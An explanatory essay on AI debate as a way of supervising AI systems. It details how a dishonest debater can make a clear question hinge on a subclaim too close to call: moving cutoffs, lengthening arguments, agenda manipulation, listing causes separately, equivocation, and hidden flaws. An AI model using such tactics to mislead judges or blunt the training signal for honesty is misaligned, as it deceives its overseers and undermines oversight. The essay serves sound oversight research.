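# Knife-edge cruxes in AI debate: when a dishonest debater makes the decision turn on a question too close to call

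## What a debate between AIs is, and when it turns on one subclaim

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for the supervisor to check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less about the subject than either of them decides which argued better. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater can gain only at the other's expense. The judge may be a person, or a model trained to predict what a person would decide.

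In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method. If honest arguments tend to beat dishonest ones, a system that practises debate for long enough should learn to answer honestly, and after training its users need only its opening answer, without the debate. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.

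The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to give accurate feedback to AI systems that are more capable than the people giving it. Debate is one candidate solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 research plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what debate still needs, including a solution to "obfuscated arguments", which are arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find.

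### How a recursive debate runs

In a debate, both debaters see the question, each states an answer (they may agree), and they take turns making brief statements up to a limit. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge might well favour him at that point. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

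The full reason for choosing a destination is a branching tree of points and replies, including average temperatures and comparisons of beaches, which neither debater mentions here. The tree is far too big to show to a judge, and the debate follows a single path down it. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to her opening claim. The path is evidence about the whole tree only because two strong opponents picked it, each looking for the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot say which of two moves is better but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

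A recursive debate narrows the dispute in explicit steps. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent (in most versions) chooses one, and the first debater splits that one in turn, until the judge can check what is left. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, shown here with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are below 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she commits herself to 11 between 50 and 100, where there are only 10. If she says 16, her count for the lower half is wrong instead. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven halvings they disagree about a single number. If that number is 91, Alice has to maintain that it is prime, and the judge can refute her by dividing it by 7.

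A decomposition is a set of subclaims and a rule for combining their answers into an answer to the main claim. For the primes, the rule is addition. In many arguments the rule is "and", so the conclusion holds if every step holds. The rule can also be a majority vote. The crux is the subclaim that decides the outcome of the debate, which in this case is whether 91 is prime.

Less tidy questions narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that submits a large change to a piece of software and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The submitter traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, saying that a software library called there does not behave as the submitter assumes. The submitter cites the library's documentation,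 but the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding anything else about the change.

If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes four levels deep, the full argument has 10,000 endpoints, and the judge inspects only one. But inspecting that endpoint is only useful if Bob knows which subclaims to challenge. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debates between human players as research for OpenAI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021 that a judge who chose the branch would just be guessing, and that the method works by drawing on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is.

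### Obfuscated arguments

The debaters may not have that knowledge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the early theory assumed an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Barnes, in her interview with Filan, called the idea of computationally unbounded debaters "totally unreasonable". When both debaters have ordinary computational limits, a dishonest one can look for a decomposition in which no one, including her, can find the false subclaim.

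Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate it. The argument has a few false steps among a great many true ones, so random checking will probably miss them, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

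In the standard illustration, x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice has to defend the false claim that x is itself prime. She divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals, and for each one she makes the subclaim that it contains no factor of x. The logic is valid, since x would be prime if all ten subclaims were true, but exactly one of them is false.

Bob can be confident that x is composite, because it fails the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that every prime passes and composite numbers almost always fail. But the test does not produce a factor, and Bob needs to know which interval contains one. If he could name the right interval every time, he could factor x, because each round of ten intervals fixes roughly one more digit of the factor. About 300 correct answers would factor a 600-digit number. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor well-chosen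 numbers of that size, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

So Bob guesses. If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, he has one chance in ten of choosing the false subclaim in the first round, and after three rounds there is one chance in a thousand that the chosen interval still contains the factor. The debate almost always ends at an interval where Alice's claim is true, so the judge checks it, finds no factor and gives Alice the win. The trick fails with a small number such as 8,051, because Bob can find its factors (83 and 97) by trying a few dozen divisions.

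Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater can present the fast test with a proof that it is sound, and might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of x. The absence of any known mistake would then count in the proof's favour. They worry about long arguments for which the honest debater cannot show that a mistake would be easy to find. A dishonest debater can always reply that the honest proof must also contain an error, even if she cannot say where. For the physics questions they used, they believed they could build dishonest arguments that nobody could tell from honest ones. Almost every step that a judge checks in such an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step would be in an honest one.

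Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up the recursion and much of the efficiency gain. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and has one side assign probabilities to the subclaims instead of looking for the false one.

### A hidden flaw, a close subclaim and a close question

Obfuscation hides where the error is. An honest debater can also get stuck when nothing is hidden, if everyone agrees which subclaim matters but nobody can show whether it is true. The relevant measure is then the margin, the distance between a value (a quantity, a count or a degree of belief) and the threshold that decides the answer. A knife-edge crux is a crux with a margin so small that the honest debater cannot show which side of the threshold the value is on. The term is not established, and most of the theory of debate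 concerns hidden flaws.

A hidden flaw takes work to find but leaves nothing to argue about once somebody finds it. Suppose a club treasurer enters a £100 bill as £10 in accounts with 400 entries. Anyone can see that the accounts are £90 wrong, but finding the mistake means going through the receipts.

Suppose a landlord wants to show that a tenant is unreliable, though she has paid her rent early in 35 months out of 36. She sent the other payment late in the evening on the day it was due, and the landlord makes the dispute depend on whether it left her account before midnight. The bank's records don't give the time. Neither of them has hidden anything, and both know which payment they are arguing about. Whether the tenant is reliable has a fairly obvious answer, but the landlord has replaced that question with a knife-edge crux, a subclaim that nobody can show to be true or false.

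Some questions, though, are close however anyone frames them. Suppose two runners have raced each other ten times and won five races each, and their best times and their average times differ by hundredths of a second. No debater made this question close, and a person who asks which runner is faster should be told that it is too close to call.

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to answer this way. In their proposal, the judge rewards a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, for instance by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To defeat the plea, the opponent has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska puts in doubt. They also warned that debate is useless if a plea of ignorance always succeeds. In the landlord's case, a verdict of "too close to call" would be true of the midnight payment but false of the tenant,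 and the landlord would welcome it.

A hidden flaw can also be a close subclaim when the quantity near the threshold is a degree of belief. Barnes and Christiano's version of the factoring example has only two intervals, and the liar picks the dividing point so that each seems about equally likely to be free of factors. If just one of the two subclaims is false, belief in each is near 50 per cent, which is as close as a belief can be. Whether an interval contains a factor of x is still a clear-cut fact, and anyone who knew the factor could check it at once. With ten equally likely intervals instead of two, belief in each subclaim rises to about 90 per cent, so the subclaims are no longer close, but the flaw is no easier to find.

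### Sixty studies of a drug

An invented example, based on an illustration in Brown-Cohen and colleagues, shows a margin in numbers. Researchers have published 60 studies of a drug, of which 40 are favourable and 20 are not. The question is whether most of the studies, meaning at least 31, support the drug. A study found to have a critical flaw stays among the 60 but no longer counts as favourable.

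The answer is clearly yes. If nine of the forty favourable studies failed, the remaining 31 would still be most of the literature. It would take ten failures, a sixth of the literature, to bring the count down to 30, which is only half.

A lie is easier to catch when the claimed margin is wide. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same proportions. Suppose Alice names 40 favourable studies and her claim of a majority is false. She must have misreported at least ten of the 40, so if Bob checks one at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she names only 31, one misreported study is enough to make her claim false, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 31. Li and colleagues' own example of a thin majority is 50 papers out of 99, where Bob has to check all 50.

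A debater who has to argue that most studies do *not* support the drug therefore has little to gain from disputing the count, because forty against twenty is not close. She would do better to concede the count and argue that the question depends on something narrower, until the decision rests on a single study whose status nobody can establish. Like the tenant, her opponent is then right about the question but unable to prove the point that decides it.

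Anyone who writes the rules for such a debate needs to know whether a protocol can distinguish closeness that a debater has manufactured from closeness that was in the evidence all along. They also need to know whether a protocol can stop debaters from benefiting from manufactured closeness, even where nobody can recognise it. A rule may do the second without the first. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses if Bob demonstrates that her decomposition is too sensitive to small errors in its subclaims. That removes the reward for resting a false conclusion on a majority of one, but Alice would also lose if the papers really did stand at 50 to 49 and she had no sturdier argument.

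## Ways to turn a clear question into a close one

To replace a clear question with a close one, a debater needs a threshold that lies near the evidence. It can be a cutoff inside a subclaim, part of the rule that combines subclaims, or a point in the judge's own mind. This division is not standard, and much of the relevant research comes from outside AI debate.

A cutoff is easiest to see when it is inside a subclaim. The landlord's question about the late payment has a cutoff at midnight, and the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure by at least five points has a cutoff at five points.

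Rules for combining evidence also have thresholds. Under a majority rule for 60 studies, the answer changes between 30 and 31 supporting studies. When an argument needs every step to hold, the threshold is the overall probability the judge requires to accept it.

"The tenant is reliable" contains no number, but if a judge has to answer yes or no, some level of evidence will leave him undecided. Barnes and Christiano built their later rules around this kind of judgment. They asked the judge which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, because a claim's truth can be unclear even when the facts are clear. Their example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes the sentence false.

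### Choosing the cutoff

Suppose the 60 drug studies measured blood pressure, and the count of 40 came from calling a study favourable if the average fall was at least three points. Nine of the forty found falls of between three and five points. A debater who argues that patients gain nothing from a fall of less than five points can move the cutoff there, which leaves 31 favourable studies out of 60. (These figures, like those in the rest of this example, are invented.)

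The drug now loses its majority if one favourable study fails, whereas before ten had to fail. Suppose one of the 31 reported a fall of 5.0 points after rounding, and the researchers have since lost the unrounded figures. The answer depends on which side of the cutoff that study belongs on, and nobody can show which side that is.

She can get a similar result without reclassifying any study, by changing which studies count. Suppose 18 of the favourable studies, and none of the others, followed their patients for less than six months. If only the longer studies count, 22 of the remaining 42 are favourable, the smallest possible majority. This works only if the criterion is related to the results. If nine of the unfavourable studies were also short, the same rule would leave 22 favourable studies out of 33, which is still two thirds.

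If the dishonest debater could defend a cutoff that left only 20 favourable studies, she would use it and win the count. She settles for a close count when every standard that would reverse the answer is too unreasonable to defend.

To choose well, she needs to know how the results are spread out and which defensible standards nearly change the majority, but not whether the doubtful study really passes. A debater who has read all 60 papers can easily work this out, but a judge who has read none can't see that other cutoffs would have left a wide margin.

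An honest debater might choose the same cutoff for a good reason. Doctors care whether an effect is large enough to matter to patients, and a six-month minimum is sensible for a drug that people take for years. The stricter standard may be the right one, in which case the evidence for the drug is weak.

### Adding steps

When a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, small doubts about the steps add up. If the steps are independent and the judge is 95 per cent confident in each, his confidence that all n steps hold is 0.95^n, which is 51.3 per cent for 13 steps and 48.8 per cent for 14. The argument as a whole is then too close to call, even though no single step looks doubtful.

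Suppose a museum attributes a painting to a seventeenth-century artist, and a sceptic demands proof of who has owned it since the artist died. The painting has been sold 14 times, and a historian would be 95 per cent confident in the record of each sale. If the records are independent, the chance that all 14 are correct is about 49 per cent.

The sceptic can mislead the judge here in two ways. The first is to treat the records as independent when they may not be. If all 14 come from one dealer's ledger, they are probably all sound or all worthless, and confidence in the whole chain should stay close to 95 per cent. The second is to replace the question of who painted the picture with the question of who owned it. If the pigments and the brushwork point to the same artist, the museum can be 95 per cent sure of the attribution while it is only 49 per cent sure that all the sales records are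 sound. When a set of steps is sufficient for a conclusion, the probability that they all hold is only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion can be true even if a step fails.

The dishonest debater needs to know which line of argument has the most steps and which steps the judge will doubt a little, but she doesn't have to find a weak step.

Honest debaters lengthen arguments too, often their own, because each step in a recursive debate has to be small enough for the judge to check. When Barnes and Christiano drew honest arguments about physics questions as trees, two of the trees had about 30 statements each when less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 100 per cent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes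 and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Such small differences matter because they compound over many steps. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 74 per cent, but at 95 per cent each it is 21 per cent.

Experts often know things for reasons they can't set out step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer much more often than they can write down an argument that supports that confidence and that a layperson could check throughout. If an expert has to write down an argument anyway, it may be much more fragile than her actual reasons.

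A dishonest debater can also follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe and look for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer.

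To defend a false claim F in formal logic, a dishonest debater can pick an unrelated proposition A with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true.

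Each statement therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being the false one. If she splits both again in the same way, she gets four statements, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, still with only one false, and the problem has become one of finding a hidden flaw, as in the factoring example. She can do all this without learning which statement is false, because she only has to know what she is unsure about.

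### Voting on the reasons instead of the conclusion

The combination rule may also involve more than one judge. The theory of judgment aggregation studies how to combine group members' yes-or-no opinions on connected questions into group opinions. Its best-known puzzle, the discursive dilemma, is that the majority opinions can contradict each other even when every member is consistent.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a court of three judges. The court must find the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and otherwise let him go.

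| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract and Judges 2 and 3 on the breach, so only Judge 3 accepts both premises.

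List and Pettit's other example starts from a clear question. Three employees who own their company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions separately, it approves a sacrifice that every member opposes.

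The employees are unanimous when they vote on the sacrifice itself, so no single change of mind can alter the result. If they vote on the three conditions instead, each condition passes by one vote, and any employee who switches one answer from yes to no can reverse the decision. If nobody can show whether the danger is serious, that question is now a knife-edge crux, though it had no influence on the decision before.

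List and Pettit prove that a better voting procedure can't remove the problem without giving something up. They require the procedure to work for any combination of rational individual opinions, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each proposition depends only on members' views of that proposition, and always in the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's opinions are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. The theorem applies even when only two people judge two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

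A group can avoid this problem by voting only on premises and accepting whatever follows from them. But List and Pettit point out that nothing independently marks some propositions as premises. One judge may reason from the contract and the breach to liability, while another who is surest that the defendant isn't liable may conclude that there was no contract or no breach. A debater can therefore argue for whichever starting point suits her.

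They also describe an escape that depends on wide margins. If a group votes on k propositions and accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, the accepted opinions never contradict each other, though the group may leave some questions open. The employees vote on four propositions, so each needs more than three quarters of the votes. Their unanimous rejection of the sacrifice passes, but the two-to-one votes on the conditions don't. The court votes on three propositions and needs more than two thirds, so it would decide nothing. List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that can act only when its members largely agree would get nothing done.

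A chair can exploit the dilemma. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank chair who wants the bank's three-member board to conclude that prices will rise, though two members disagree. He replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two other propositions, "the economy will grow" and "if the economy grows, prices will rise". Each passes by two votes to one, with different majorities, and together they imply that prices will rise.

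Dietrich asks which voting rules would prevent this and defines several degrees of protection. Basic agenda-insensitivity means the chair can't reverse the board's verdict on a proposition by changing what else is on the agenda. Full agenda-insensitivity extends this to verdicts the board has only implied. Focal agenda-insensitivity covers only verdicts that every member shares, whether the group states or implies them, such as the employees' rejection of the pay sacrifice.

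His results are mostly negative. Full protection on an agenda with more than one issue requires either a dictator, whose opinions always become the group's, or a rule that gives the same answers regardless of what members think. A group that wants both basic and focal protection, and that respects complete agreement among its members, needs a dictator for nearly every agenda with more than two issues.

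The exceptions are agendas made up of cutoffs on a single scale, such as "prices will rise by at most 3 per cent" and "prices will rise by at most 5 per cent". With an odd number of members, majority votes on these propositions always match the opinion of the median member, so they never conflict, and dropping one cutoff doesn't change the result on another. The chair can still control how close a vote is by choosing the cutoff. Suppose nine members expect prices to rise by 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. "At most 5 per cent" passes by eight votes to one, while "at most 3 per cent" passes by five to four. A debater can therefore make a clear question close by moving the cutoff, even when the judges' majority votes are consistent.

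These theorems show that manipulation is possible for some patterns of opinion, but not how common those patterns are. They also concern groups, whereas a debate often has one judge. A single judge whose yes-or-no opinions are consistent can't face the dilemma, but one who accepts every claim he thinks more likely than not can. If he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the contract was valid, a two-thirds chance that the defendant broke it, and a one-third chance of both, he will accept each premise and reject the conclusion, as the court did.

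The debater needs to know which opinions each voter holds, because the vote totals are not enough. If the same two employees had accepted all three conditions, each condition would still have passed by two to one, but the sacrifice would have passed by the same margin.

Shifting the debate from a conclusion to the reasons for it is often innocent. Legal doctrine requires courts to decide whether there was a contract and whether it was breached before they rule on liability. Recursive debate always proceeds this way, so an honest debater also makes this shift whenever she answers a challenge.

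### Listing causes separately

Adding steps to a conjunction lowers a judge's belief in it. Splitting a claim into alternatives can raise the judge's belief in the claim, even when the alternatives add nothing to it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might not start into four to eight branches, depending on the version. In one experiment, they asked mechanics to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimate how many belonged under each of seven branches, such as the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems". A second group of mechanics saw a version without three of the main branches.

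The causes on the missing branches still existed, so the second group should have moved all of those cases to "all other problems", but they moved too few. College students also failed to allow for what the diagram left out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a category more weight when the diagram split it into two branches than when it appeared as one.

In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built these effects into support theory, a general account of probability judgments. According to the theory, people tend to think an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen.

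A debater could use this on a judge who has to decide whether a contractor's errors caused a bridge to collapse. Suppose the judge gives the contractor's errors a 30 per cent chance when the only alternative is "something else". The debater then lists the possible errors separately, as weak concrete, misplaced steel, supports removed too early and missed inspections, but leaves floods, bad ground and design faults under "something else". If the longer list raises the judge's total for the contractor to about 50 per cent, the question has become close without any new evidence. These figures are invented, and the fault-tree experiments don't show how large the shift would be in a debate, where an opponent can list the other causes.

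This depends more on knowing the judge than on knowing the bridge. The dishonest debater needs a rough idea of how likely he thinks an explanation is and how he will respond to a longer list. She can move his estimate towards even odds by dividing an unlikely explanation into alternatives, which makes it seem more likely, or by dividing a likely one into steps that must all hold, which makes it seem less likely.

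No list can include every cause, and an honest engineer may list the contractor's errors in detail because those are what she inspected. The longer list may also improve the judge's estimate by alerting him to a real possibility he had never thought of, such as supports coming down too early. But if he takes the list to be complete, it misleads him about everything under "something else". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people put too little probability under "all other". Roughly, these are that people may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which causes belong in which category (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the diagram left out nothing important (credibility).

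### Using a word with two meanings

A debater can also leave a judge undecided by making unclear claims. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that this happened often in the debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Expert debaters argued about short physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics, and one debater always defended a wrong answer. In the structured version of these debates, arguments could be at most 250 characters long, which left little room for definitions.

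The basic trick uses a claim, X, that has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is true but doesn't support the debater's answer, while the strong reading would support it but is false. She argues that X is true and that X implies her answer. If her opponent disputes X, she says she meant the weak reading, and if he disputes the implication, she uses the strong one.

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose total displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement increases. The debater could defend the increase by talking about the ice alone and the overflow by talking about the whole iceberg. Barnes and colleagues found that the honest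 debater could sometimes explain this switch to the judge, but not reliably.

Counting primes gives a simpler case. Suppose the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them are no greater than 5, which is true, and that two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second subclaim is true, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second subclaim is false, because only 7 is left.

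Both meanings of "between" give a clear answer here, but if the judge thinks she is equally likely to have meant either, he would be only 50 per cent confident that what she said is true. He would be unsure what she meant, but not about any prime. The landlord's question doesn't have this ambiguity, because everyone knows what "before midnight" means.

A debater who wants to do this must know which readings are plausible and be able to switch between them without the judge noticing. Recursive debate can help her, because the judge mostly looks at one small part of the argument. As Barnes told Filan, someone who sees a phrase in only one context can easily read it one way and never realise it meant something else elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues later let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from before the challenge, which makes it harder to keep both meanings available.

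Telling judges to vote against anyone who was ambiguous wouldn't have worked, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Even "weight" had two reasonable meanings in the iceberg debates. It could mean the mass of the ice times gravity or the downward force the ice exerts, which is slightly different because the air supports the ice a little. An honest debater can ask which of two known meanings her opponent intends, but when the concept is unfamiliar, there may not be enough room in the text the judge can read to clear up every ambiguity.

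While building dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that several promising puzzles didn't specify enough to settle the answer, and that there was a fairly reasonable case for a different answer.

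## Why a close subclaim favours the dishonest debater

A close subclaim helps a dishonest debater only if her opponent can't settle it. He may fail because the evidence is too noisy or because the calculation is too long, and a remedy for one problem doesn't help with the other.

### Noisy evidence and long calculations

Suppose 60 per cent of a city's residents support a new tram line, and two debaters disagree about whether most residents do. Someone who asks one resident at random and takes the reply as the answer will be right with probability 0.6. More generally, suppose each check is right with probability 0.5 + m, where m is the margin, and the judge goes by the majority of many independent checks. To keep his chance of error below a, it is enough to make about

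ln(1/a) / (2m²)

checks, where ln is the natural logarithm. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

For a 5 per cent chance of error, that means about 150 interviews if support is at 60 per cent, 15,000 at 51 per cent, and 1.5 million at 50.1 per cent. A little under half as many interviews as the formula gives would be enough, but the exact number also grows with the inverse square of the margin. A debater who moves a cutoff so that the margin shrinks to a tenth of its size therefore makes the honest debater need a hundred times as many interviews, with little effort of her own.

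The checks also have to be independent. If 150 engineers all rely on the same faulty instrument, they will make the same error, and asking another thousand who use it won't help. In the example of the tenant's late payment, we have nothing left to sample, because the bank's records don't give the time of payment.

Enough interviews will eventually settle the tram question, but no number of checks will settle whether the 10^30th decimal digit of pi is even. The answer is definite and involves no noise, but finding it would take a faster method or a much faster computer than anyone has. If 15,000 mathematicians were asked, each would be guessing, with probability 0.5 of being right, so m is zero. The debaters who can't find the factors of an enormous number are in the same position.

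### One lie among five claims

An invented example shows how much a lie helps a dishonest debater when it can't be located. Alice claims that most of nine gold coins are genuine. She needs five genuine coins to be right, but there are only four. Each fake is exactly one gram too light. Both debaters know that coins 6 to 9 are fakes. They have also weighed coins 1 to 5 together, but never separately, and found them one gram short, so they know that exactly one of those five is a fake. The judge can have only one coin tested in a laboratory.

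In a plain recursive debate, Alice claims that coins 1 to 5 are all genuine, and Bob has to pick one coin to contest. He is certain that her conclusion is false, but he doesn't know which coin is the fake, so he guesses. Four times in five, the laboratory finds that the coin he picked is genuine, and the judge rules for Alice.

Alice would do worse by telling the truth. To show that most of the coins are fakes, she would have to name five fakes. She knows that coins 6 to 9 are fakes but would have to guess the fifth. Bob would contest the guess, and she would win one time in five. So Alice wins 80 per cent of the time with the lie and 20 per cent with the truth, although both debaters know which claim is true. She could do better with the truth if the rules let her offer the joint weighing as her argument.

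As with the drug studies, the close count matters because it lets her get by with a single lie. If only three coins were genuine, her list of five would contain at least two fakes, and she would survive at most three times in five. But a close count doesn't protect her against an opponent who knows which coin is fake, because he will contest that coin and win every time.

More rounds make the lie safer, as in the factoring example. If Alice could keep splitting her false claim into five subclaims, with one hidden lie each time, Bob would catch her only one time in 625 after four rounds. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an opponent who picks at random among q subclaims in each of d rounds needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw, so the debaters get almost no signal during training that lying is a mistake.

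### Trading a bad case for a coin flip

A dishonest debater who has no hidden lie can still look for a crux that is equally likely to go either way. Suppose she would lose 90 per cent of the time if the judge decided the original question. If she can make the decision depend on such a crux instead, she loses only 50 per cent of the time.

The dishonest debater doesn't have to turn every debate into a coin flip. If she succeeds in half of her debates and argues the original question in the rest, she wins 30 per cent overall, up from 10 per cent. Unlike the hidden fake, a coin flip never makes her the favourite. A debater with the better case would be worse off using this tactic, because it would cut her chance of winning from 90 per cent to 50 per cent.

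The sample-size formula can be used to estimate roughly how this affects the reward in training. If honest answers win nine times in ten, their margin over chance is 0.4, and about ten debates are enough to show that they have an advantage. If a dishonest system can steer 95 per cent of debates to a coin flip, honest answers win only 52 per cent of the time, and it takes about 3,700 debates to show the advantage with the same confidence. If it can steer all of them, no number of debates will show any advantage.

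Barnes and Christiano noticed a related problem with rewarding debaters only for winning. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will beat an honest opponent who says 98 per cent whenever the claim is true, which is nearly always. They proposed scoring the debaters' probabilities with a rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that debaters do best on average by stating what they believe.

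A rule like this would penalise a debater for claiming certainty about a question that is too close to call. But it wouldn't discourage her from choosing that question as the crux, because she can truthfully put the probability at 50 per cent and avoid the penalty.

### Who chooses the crux

Suppose an honest debater has an argument with five true steps. She can prove four beyond dispute, but her evidence for the fifth is so thin that the judge is as likely as not to reject it. If the judge picks one step at random to decide the debate, the honest debater loses one time in ten. If a dishonest opponent picks the step, he chooses the fifth, and she loses five times in ten.

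When the dishonest debater makes the claim, it is safer to let her opponent choose which step to contest. He can ignore a knife-edge crux and pick a step he can show to be false. This fails if he can't find the false step, as with the coins, or if she has split the claim so that every false step is also too close to call.

Barnes and Christiano considered choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals for the next subclaim. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever her proposal was chosen, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. To prevent this, they had both debaters say after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next subclaim. If both are, a random draw decides who chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends.

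A small fee is unlikely to deter a debater whose chance of winning would rise from 10 to 50 per cent, since that gain is worth two fifths of a win to her. If her opponent always pays too, and a single draw decides which of them sets the course of the debate, she has a 50 per cent chance of winning half the time and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, which gives her a 30 per cent chance overall.

Barnes and Christiano also gave the honest debater a way around a bad crux by adding a question to every round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed in that round? The tenant's defender could then dispute the step from one late payment to "unreliable" instead of arguing about the midnight payment. This works only if the judge can see that the step is weak and the defender is the one who chooses which to dispute.

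### Who has to prove it

A judge who can't settle a crux still has to name a winner, unless the rules allow a draw. He then rules against the side with the burden of proof. If the landlord has to prove that the payment was late, the landlord loses every time and gains nothing by raising the question. If the tenant has to prove that it was on time, the landlord wins every time, which is better for him than a coin flip.

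A rule can't put the burden of proof on the dishonest debater, because the judge doesn't know who that is. The rule has to assign the burden to a role, such as making a claim or disputing one, and a dishonest debater may have either role. In the coin debate the burden is on Bob, since Alice wins unless he finds the fake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the opposite in prover-estimator debate, where the debater who questions the claim wins if neither side can locate a flaw.

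If the judge in the coin debate ruled against Alice whenever she couldn't prove her whole claim, her lie would fail, but the judge would also reject the claim of an honest dealer who had five genuine coins out of nine and could test only one.

An honest claimant can reply that her opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, as with the fast test for primes. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why this may not persuade the judge. The reply may be false. She may not know whether it is true. Or she may know from having seen many similar arguments, but have no way to convey that experience to the judge.

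A stricter standard of proof moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. If a claimant has to make the judge 95 per cent sure, a subclaim that the judge thinks is 50 per cent likely clearly fails, and the knife-edge cruxes are now the subclaims for which the evidence supports about 95 per cent confidence. A dishonest opponent can also do without a knife-edge crux and look for a true subclaim that the honest debater can support to only 90 per cent. There are probably many more of these than true subclaims that look 50 per cent likely.

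### Errors when nobody can lie

A judge who hears only part of the evidence will make some mistakes even if the debaters can't lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied this with a game-theory model in *Debates and Decisions*. A listener must choose between two options and wants the one that at least three of five equally important aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the listener has time for only two arguments. To make an argument, a debater proves that one aspect favours his side, so he can leave out evidence but can't invent it.

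Each aspect can favour either option, which gives 32 possible cases. The listener decides in advance which arguments will persuade him, and the two economists looked for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes. If one debater gives both arguments and the listener accepts any two, he makes a mistake in ten cases. He can reduce this to four by accepting only certain pairs. If the debaters speak at the same time, with one argument each, the best rule leads to five mistakes, counting a 50 per cent chance of error as half a mistake. If one speaks first and the other replies, the best rule leads to three.

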